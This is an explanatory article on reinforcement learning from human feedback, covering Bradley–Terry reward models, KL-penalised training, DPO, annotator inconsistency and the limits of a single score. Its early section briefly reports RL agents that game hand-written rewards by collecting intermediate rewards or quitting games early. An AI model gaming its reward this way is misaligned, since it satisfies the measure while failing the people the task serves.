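# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how reward models stand in for human preferences, and what they lose

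## How does a machine learn preferences from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score any output with a single number, which is higher for the kind of output people picked. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that score well. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, but it is now best known for turning language models, which on their own only continue a text, into assistants that follow instructions.

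Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to get more of it. This system is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Annotators are the people who judge the outputs, and a comparison is a single label recording which of two outputs an annotator preferred.

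### Why people compare outputs

In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone has to write the reward function. In a video game, the reward can be the score, but for most other tasks it is hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects real cases of this, including agents that accumulate intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Writing a formula for the helpfulness of an answer would be even harder.

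People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate. Having a person reward each attempt directly would be expensive, since reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so a reward model stands in for the annotator. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment, and the learned model supplied the reward for the rest.

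Annotators could mark each output out of ten, but in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. Comparisons were almost as useful as scores for training on synthetic tasks. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert argues that one of the main reasons preference data work so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

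### From choices to scores

The best-documented early example for language models is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it with the help of about 40 contractors, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first trained GPT-3 to reproduce example answers to about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model served as the base policy, which is the model before any training on the reward.

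The team then sampled outputs for 33,000 prompts, mostly from the fine-tuned models, and had annotators rank four to nine at a time. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Because the pairs from one ranking are far from independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one data set, so they processed all the pairs for a prompt together. The reward model was a language model of six billion parameters, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

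Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one answer over another, for example on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert notes that in Anthropic's early work, as elsewhere, developers reduced these ratings to a record of which answer was preferred before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference.

To fit scores to choices, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. A hard rule ("people always pick the higher-scoring output") would fail at once, because annotators disagree; those who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The standard assumption is therefore a statement about probabilities. It is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the chance that an annotator prefers output A to output B to be

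P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here r is the score and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% of choices go to A, and if A's score is higher by 2, it predicts 88%. The gap is the log odds of the choice, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of the other answer. For example, 88% against 12% is odds of about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

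The fitting itself uses the logistic loss. For every comparison, the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. Suppose that it currently scores A one point above B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31, and if the annotator chose B, it is 1.31. At a gap of two points the figures are 0.13 and 2.13, so a wider gap is a larger bet on the same outcome. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. In this sense a well-fitted score records how people's choices split.

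If every annotator chooses A, the gap between the rewards for A and B can grow without limit, because widening it always lowers the loss. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator responds at random, since people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. This caps any predicted preference at 95%.

Data sets seldom contain many opinions on the same pair. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, sent only 5% of their queries to several annotators. The reward model must therefore estimate how annotators would split on a pair from single choices on many similar pairs, and the formula extends those estimates to pairs that nobody has judged. If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, then A scores two points above C, and the predicted preference for A over C is 88%, even if nobody has compared them.

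Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because both predict the same choices. Comparisons therefore determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, and they do not settle whether an answer about tax law with a score of 4 is better than a poem with a score of 3. Nor does a score of 4 mean that an answer is good, since the chosen answer only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Developers set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

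### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model is trained, the last stage needs no new human labels. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the work on language models described here, the algorithm was usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small.

Maximising the score alone goes badly. Ziegler and colleagues expected a policy trained only to raise a positive-sentiment score to drift into incoherent text, so they charged it for moving away from the base policy. The usual objective is to maximise, on average over prompts,

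expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy and π₀ the base policy. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), for a prompt x and an output y. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the old one would rarely have produced. The KL weight λ (most papers write β) sets the price of leaving, so a small λ means strong optimisation of the reward.

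The penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, and it preserves some variety. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, annotators judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Runs with the same λ that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended up with quite different divergences, so for some experiments the team adjusted λ during training to reach a target divergence.

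This objective has an exact solution, which is useful for seeing what the training aims at:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

The best policy gives each output its base probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and divided by the total Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, we can rearrange the objective for each prompt into λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence between π and this distribution. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π equals this distribution.

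Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, that the base policy gives the better one 10% of the time, and that the better one scores 2 points more. The solution then depends heavily on λ:

| KL weight λ | Chance of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% |

At λ = 1, the base odds of the better answer are multiplied by 7.4, which equals the predicted odds that annotators prefer it. At λ = 0.5, the factor is squared, to about 55, so the choice of λ alone can turn an 88% preference into near certainty. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z(x). Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. An output with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability however high its score, because the solution only reweights the base policy's probabilities.

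Nobody can calculate this policy directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. PPO approaches it by sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, avoids both the sum and the separate reward model. They solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x), and substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z(x) term they share cancels, leaving a logistic loss on the policy's own probabilities. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied score gap is λ log 4, which at λ = 1 predicts an 80% preference. Developers can then train directly on a fixed set of comparisons, with no reinforcement learning loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*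 (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training, and in the original tests, on models of up to six billion parameters, it did about as well as PPO or better. DPO still treats each choice as a noisy reading of a difference between two scores, so an objection to Bradley–Terry as an account of human choice applies to DPO too.

### Where the method came from

The statistics are much older than RLHF. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and psychologists developed closely related rules for choice in the same decade. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the underlying idea to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 and Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures. They focus on what RLHF inherited from this history, above all the assumption that any preference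 can be quantified, which a minority of economists reject. They also point out that reinforcement learning developed alongside control theory, where a reward is a stable function of the situation, whereas people's preferences change over time.

Kaufmann and colleagues date the modern form to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. Early systems were small, and some handled tasks with four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced those features with deep networks and applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long while the agent was still training.

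Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model of 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four continuations 5,000 times, and annotators preferred the style of the model trained on these choices to the original's 86% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and InstructGPT extended the approach to whatever customers typed. The InstructGPT result greatly strengthened the case for the method, because annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The name "RLHF" came into use only in 2021 and 2022.

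### Human comparisons in 2026

Leading developers still use human comparisons, though no longer as the only source of feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. According to the system card, this stage of training aims to make the model's behaviour fit the company's constitution, a written statement of values. Anthropic has also described using such principles to judge outputs during training, a form of AI feedback in which a model applies a written standard instead of an annotator choosing between responses.

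Google (2026) lists human-preference data, instruction data and reinforcement learning data in a summary of Gemini's training data written for the European Union, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which covers a model built for harder reasoning, lists human preferences and adds reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. OpenAI has been vaguer. The training-data passage of its GPT-5 system card, reproduced in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, mentions information from users, human trainers and researchers but does not specifically mention comparisons.

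Developers can do without human annotators in mathematics and in other tasks with a rule that a program can check. Lambert describes pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected answer is incorrect. These pairs go into the same logistic loss as human choices. Cost is one reason to look for substitutes for human annotators. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at around $500,000. He writes that the mix of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is unknown.

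### Where problems can enter

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) group the method's problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. A smaller group comes from training the reward model and the policy together. They also separate tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could fix, from fundamental ones, which require another method or extra safeguards. They count mistakes by tired or hurried annotators as tractable, and people's inability to judge some tasks well even with full information and plenty of time as fundamental. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. Because the stages run in sequence, a mistake in the feedback can reach the policy even when fitting the reward model and training the policy both work as intended.

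## What does a person's choice between two answers express?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is short and friendly, and says an occasional dose is fine. Answer B is longer and more formal, and warns that the combination can strain the kidneys. An annotator picks B, though she thinks it only slightly better. She chose it for the warning because she took "better" to mean safer rather than more pleasant to read, but she is not certain the warning is correct. If she had looked it up, or pictured a worried reader facing four paragraphs, she might have picked A. The data set records only that she preferred B, not her reason, her doubt or how slight the preference was.

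The missing facts affect what the model should learn. If she chose B for its warning, the model should learn to mention risks, but if she chose it because it looked thorough, the same label rewards length. One comparison cannot show which reason she had, so developers would also need comparisons in which a short answer includes the warning. Her doubt matters too, because a developer who knew about it could send the pair to a pharmacist.

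A two-way label carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and only if both answers were equally likely to win. If the developer could already predict with 88% confidence that B would win, the label adds about half a bit on average. A five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" could carry up to 2.3 bits. It records how strongly the person prefers an answer, but not why. Many two-way labels together show how reliably one answer wins, but not how much the difference matters. For example, everyone may prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, even if nobody cares much about the mistake.

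### Every reward learner assumes a way of choosing

The Bradley–Terry model is only one of the assumptions that a learner can make about how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, place it in a much larger family by treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. The chance that the person chooses option c is

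P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c leads to, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The choice sharpness β describes how reliably the person picks what they value more. With two options one point apart, β = 0.2 gives the better one 55% of choices, β = 1 gives it 73%, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β = 3 gives it 95%.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What a robot can infer |
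|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two behaviours on show | The chosen behaviour has the higher reward |
| Demonstration | Any behaviour the person could have shown | The demonstrated behaviour is at or near the best |
| Correction, such as pushing a robot's arm | Any push | The path after this push beats the paths after other pushes |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping now beats what the robot was about to do |

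How much a choice reveals depends on the options. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. A person compares two paths to the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug. The robot can conclude that walking on the rug is not desirable, but it learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. If the person had demonstrated a path around the rug, the alternatives would have included paths that never reach the goal, so the robot could also conclude that reaching it is not bad. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

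The robot can also be wrong about which options the owner was choosing between. If the owner switched it off to save the battery, the robot would be wrong to infer that it was about to do something terrible. This mistake is less likely with comparisons, because the options are on the screen.

A harder problem is that β and r enter the formula only as a product, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can produce the same choices. Reversing the signs of both β and r also leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data fit equally well if people systematically choose what they like least. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd readings. The assumption that people mostly choose what they prefer is very reasonable,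 but it has to come from outside the data.

### Rewards collected or chances missed

The formula also leaves open which feature of the behaviour people judge. When annotators compare stretches of behaviour, such as the short video clips that Christiano and colleagues used, learners usually assume that people go by partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people go by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best behaviour available. When actions have predictable results,

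regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)],

where V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a given position.

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination, five steps away. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other, two steps away. The van scores −2 in both clips, so partial return predicts an even split. The best possible total from the start is −5. After the first clip the van needs three more steps, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After the second it needs seven, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The logistic function converts this difference of 4 into a 98% preference for driving towards the destination, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

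Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned a driving game with known rewards, including 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After the team removed people who had not understood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. Guessing at random gives an average logistic loss of 0.69. Partial return reduced the loss to 0.62 and regret reduced it to 0.57. Regret described people better, but neither account predicted individual choices well, since even a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of only about 57%.

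With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, reward functions learned through regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned through partial return. With several hundred preferences or more, both kinds always did. The team had collected a second batch of clips specifically to help partial return, and without that batch it did worse than driving at random. The regret account, however, assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible in fields where they lack expertise.

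The two accounts agree when people compare a chatbot's complete answers to a single prompt. Both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so V(start) cancels and only the difference in reward remains. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most training of language models involves such single-step decisions. The accounts differ when someone judges one turn of a long conversation, or an agent's first hour of work on a bug that it has not yet fixed. If annotators judge progress but the learning algorithm treats their choices as judgments of reward already collected, it learns a measure of progress and uses it as reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

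People can also switch between these ways of judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer participants towards a target way of judging without changing what counted as a reward. Showing people the calculated regret or partial return brought their choices close to the target, and so did training them to use it. Rewording the question alone had a significant effect only in some settings. The effect of training disappeared when people had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because the procedure was tiring. These methods are useful to developers, but they also show that a preference data set partly reflects how somebody phrased the question.

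### Would the same person choose the same answer again?

If a label expresses a settled preference, the annotator should give the same label a week later, but developers rarely check this. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons a gap of that size could be chance. The remaining 32% may not all be reversals, since people could also answer "about the same" the second time.

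A person who repeats their choice only 68% of the time can still have a real preference. Leaving ties aside, someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% chance of picking the favourite corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4 between the two answers.

People are less consistent when choices are harder. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the three cases designed to be easy, participants in the larger of two studies gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the controversial cases of both studies, participants departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time on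 average. Mistaken clicks do not explain this, because participants in the larger study went back less than 2% of the time when asked to confirm their choice. Participants were less consistent when they responded more slowly and when they found a case difficult, so the inconsistency is likely to be concentrated in the cases where developers most want guidance.

Random wavering does limited damage, because the logistic formula allows for it and more labels average it out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept this defence for people who weigh real considerations differently from day to day. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, they write, and training on it can be reasonable. They object to treating two other cases the same way. In the first, the person has no opinion and answers only because the form requires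 it. Survey researchers have called such answers non-attitudes since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people's political answers changed almost at random between interviews. In the second, the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as wording or order. Averaging does not remove a bias of this kind if everyone shares it. Psychologists have long known that "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices, and that people may choose one option yet rate the other higher.

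Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in existing data. One annotator had rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another had given a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request that the team judged equivalent. Across such pairs, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

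These figures probably overstate the problem for comparisons, because they come from numerical ratings, which people find hard to use consistently. A person who rates a greeting at 10 and later at 100 might still choose reliably between two greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable preferences, and they leave open whether filtering annotators would improve the trained model. Their strongest point is that annotators who choose consistently may still be answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. A consistency test would not detect this difference, because both could repeat their choices perfectly.

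### Three jobs an annotator might be doing

The question annotators should answer depends on what the developer wants the label for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may hold authority, in which case their decision counts because of whom they represent, and the designers should follow it even if they disagree with it.

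| Role | Whom to ask | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Some annotators have misread the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Someone is mistaken |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Opinion in the community is divided |
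| Authority | A randomly chosen, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | The group needs a fair way to decide, such as a vote |

How much weight the annotator's choice of the kidney warning deserves depends on her role. If she is applying the judgement of a company that wants short, friendly answers, she has made an error and the company can overrule her. If she is giving evidence about drug safety, a pharmacist's label should count for more than hers. Her choice should not be treated as a vote with authority of its own, because voting does not change whether a drug combination is safe.

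Published work mixes these roles. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened annotators partly for agreement with those preferences. This fits the role of extension. Yet their instructions asked for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne argues leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Coyne reads this as a search for independent evidence, made slightly less independent by a chat channel in which the researchers discussed hard cases with the workers.

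Authority is the most demanding role, and Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any. A group might acquire some if it were either randomly chosen or representative, and if the company agreed to be bound by its judgments. A few dozen contractors selected for their skill do not meet these conditions. His closest examples from the literature are also imperfect. In jury learning, for example, the developer decides which groups sit on a simulated jury and in what proportion, and so keeps much of the power.

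Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for different qualities. Designers could settle the chatbot's tone themselves, ask knowledgeable people about dosages, sample the community about offensive language, and let a representative group decide whether the system should take sides in political controversies. They would still have to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict. Asking annotators only which answer is better hides that decision by leaving it to each of them.

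### Are preferences the right target?

Even a perfectly measured preference might be the wrong thing to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much work on AI alignment treats preferences as basic, when people construct them from reasons and values. In economics, a preference is only an ordering of options. Two annotators may choose the same answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is polite, and they will disagree about the next answer that is honest and rude. A system that learns only the ordering can't reliably predict what each of them would choose next.

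They also doubt that every pair of options has an ordering. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, slightly higher wages abroad should make moving the better choice, but for many people they would not. A form with two buttons still requires a choice. If the answers split evenly, the reward model learns a gap of zero, just as it would for two equally good soup recipes.

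Preferences also change. Aiming for what people would want if they were better informed would deal with the annotator who had not looked up the drug interaction. It does not help when someone's values change for reasons other than information, because neither preference is then better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people hold preferences at several levels and over different time spans, so it is unclear which level should prevail. There are also preferences that no assistant should serve, such as a wish to hurt somebody. For these reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and objects that current methods treat preferences as uniform and static.

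The best case for keeping preferences in practice draws on concessions in the same paper. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work in narrow settings, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another. They also point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows the instructions, rather than report what they personally want. On this view, RLHF already uses preferences as data about a standard, and only the usual description of the method is wrong. Comparisons are also practical, because even with a written standard, someone has to decide which of two answers meets it better.

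This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it creates two problems. If an annotator's choice is data about a standard, she can be wrong about it in ways she could hardly be wrong about her own preference, except through carelessness. Her reasons and doubts then become part of the evidence, and the two-way label discards them. Developers also have to say what the standard is and who set it. A company that writes the guidelines alone and hires people to apply them is, in Coyne's terms, extending its own judgement, however many people it hires.

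## What does a single score keep and discard from people's choices?

A label that records only which of two answers an annotator preferred leaves out their reasons and doubts. Fitting a score to many such labels loses more information, even with tireless annotators and unlimited data, because a reward model gives each answer a single number, and people's choices might not follow any pattern that one number per answer can produce.

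### The closest score

With enough comparisons, developers would know what share of people choose each answer in every pair of answers to a prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats a table of these percentages as the preference information in the data. If "A beat B" appears 60 times and "B beat A" 40 times, the entry for that pair is 60%. With ten answers to a prompt, the table has 45 entries. A reward model has to reproduce them from ten scores, and because only the differences between scores count, it has just nine numbers to set, so it can't match most tables of 45 percentages exactly.

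A score matches the table exactly if the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B), where h is some positive number attached to each answer. The score is then log h. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such an h always exists when the chosen answers come from one source and the rejected answers come independently from another, say a strong model and a weak one. They consider it a warning sign if somebody wrote the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then far from independent, though some score may still fit such data.

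When no score matches, training still produces one. Suppose that a share q of people choose A over B and the model predicts p. The average logistic loss on this pair is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p).

H(q) is the loss that even a perfect prediction would have, and the scores can't change it. The rest is the KL divergence between the real split and the predicted one, which better predictions can reduce. The total loss adds these terms over the whole data set, so a pair that makes up 10% of the comparisons counts ten times as much as a pair that makes up 1%. With that weighting, training adjusts the scores to bring their predictions as close as possible to the table. Mathematicians call the closest member of a restricted family a projection. Projecting a point onto a plane, for example, discards its height above the plane.

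More data brings the fitted scores closer to the scores that best match a table of choice percentages, but it can't remove the error that remains when no scores match the table exactly. Pukdee and colleagues checked this with synthetic choices. They made one table that scores could match exactly, then altered it into another that no scores could match, keeping the closest scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came about equally near to those closest scores in both cases. The predicted percentages were off by an average of 2.8 points for the first table and 6.6 points for the second.

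### Adding up around a loop

There is a simple test for whether a score can match the table. If scores generate the choices, the log odds of A over B are r(A) − r(B), and going around a loop from A to B to C and back gives

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the converse also holds. If the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared answers, we can set one answer's score to 0 and find any other answer's score by adding the log odds along a path between them. Every path gives the same total, so the scores are consistent.

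This requirement is stricter than ruling out majorities that go in circles, because the sizes of the majorities must also fit together. Many preference data sets cannot visibly violate it. If each prompt has only one pair of answers, there are no loops, and a separate score for every answer could match any percentages. The restriction still matters there, because the reward model's predictions for pairs that nobody has compared always fit together, whether or not people's choices would.

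In Xing's main example, the best of three answers is A, followed by B and then C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 88% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, so the majority picks the better answer in each pair. In log odds, these rates are 0.4, 2.0 and 0.4. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, but a single score can match all three rates only if the sum is zero. With the first two rates unchanged, people would have to choose A over C with log odds of 2.4, or 92% of the time.

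What does training do with these choices? At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove for Bradley–Terry models in general. Suppose that developers compare the three pairs equally often. The averages are then easy to work out:

- A wins 60% and 60%, an average of 60%.
- B wins 40% and 88%, an average of 64%.
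- C wins 40% and 12%, an average of 26%.

B has the highest average, so B gets the highest score. (Voting theorists know this way of ranking as the Borda count.) With C's score set to 0, the exact solution is about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, which leads to these predictions:

| Pair | People's choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
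| B over C | 88% | 75% |

Every prediction is off by 13 points, which is enough to rank B above A even though people chose A more often. Xing's approximation for small log odds shows why. It treats the projection as a least-squares fit, which divides the surplus around the loop equally among the three pairs. A third of 2.0 is 0.67, and subtracting this from the log odds of A over B gives 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27.

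The ranking also depends on how often the developers showed people each pair. If they had compared A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the same percentages would give a fitted prediction of 52% for A over B, and A would come first. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever no score fits exactly, some change in how often outputs appear in the comparisons will change the differences between the fitted scores. Training can greatly amplify a small difference. If a developer trains a policy on the original scores with a KL weight of 0.05, the gap of 0.13 between B and A multiplies the odds of B over A by more than ten.

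### Close differences and hidden ones

Why would people choose like this? Xing's explanation is that they do not notice everything that matters, and that how much they notice varies from pair to pair. In the model,

log odds of a choice = default + a × real difference.

The real difference is how much better one answer is than the other, as judged by someone who has taken in everything relevant. The attention multiplier a scales that difference to give its effect on the choice, and it can exceed 1. The default covers whatever pushes people towards one answer regardless of merit, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. The formula comes from the economics of rational inattention, where people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of looking more closely. In the idealised version, a is one divided by the cost of information. Xing treats the formula as a simplified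 description that this theory motivates but does not strictly imply for real annotators.

Suppose two answers to the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets give the same advice in slightly different words. The real difference in value is only 0.1, and people see all of it (a = 1), so the log odds are 0.1 and 52% choose the better answer. Now suppose two answers are equally fluent, but one states a safe maximum dose and the other a dangerous one. The real difference is 5, but hardly anybody checks doses, so a = 0.02. The log odds are again 0.1, and 52% choose the better answer. A reward model fitted to either pair learns the same gap of 0.1, whether the answers are close in value or people miss most of a large difference.

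In the three-answer example, Xing sets the real values of A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. The multipliers that produce the choices are then 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. People could miss the largest difference, between A and C, if B and C were two drafts of the same text and A was a quite different text. A wrong figure in C would stand out next to B, but a reader comparing C with A might go by general impression and miss it.

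If the multiplier a were the same for every pair, it would not distort the ranking. The fitted scores would be the real values multiplied by a, and the loops would sum to zero. Some evidence suggests that attention, or something like it, varies a great deal between people. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the real difference was known. The slope linking that difference to the log odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. The task tested eyesight, not values, and the slope reflects effort and acuity as well as attention. Still, if people who varied this much labelled different pairs in a preference data set, the multiplier would differ between pairs.

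A default can distort the ranking even when it passes the loop test. Suppose every annotator gives longer answers a bonus in proportion to their length. The bonus then behaves exactly like part of the score, so the loops sum to zero. If A is better than B by 1, a is 0.5 and B's extra length is worth 1, the log odds of choosing A are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and only 38% choose A. The fitted score reproduces these choices perfectly but ranks B above A. So although failing the loop test shows that the score has lost something, passing it doesn't show that the score measures quality.

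### What more labels cannot settle

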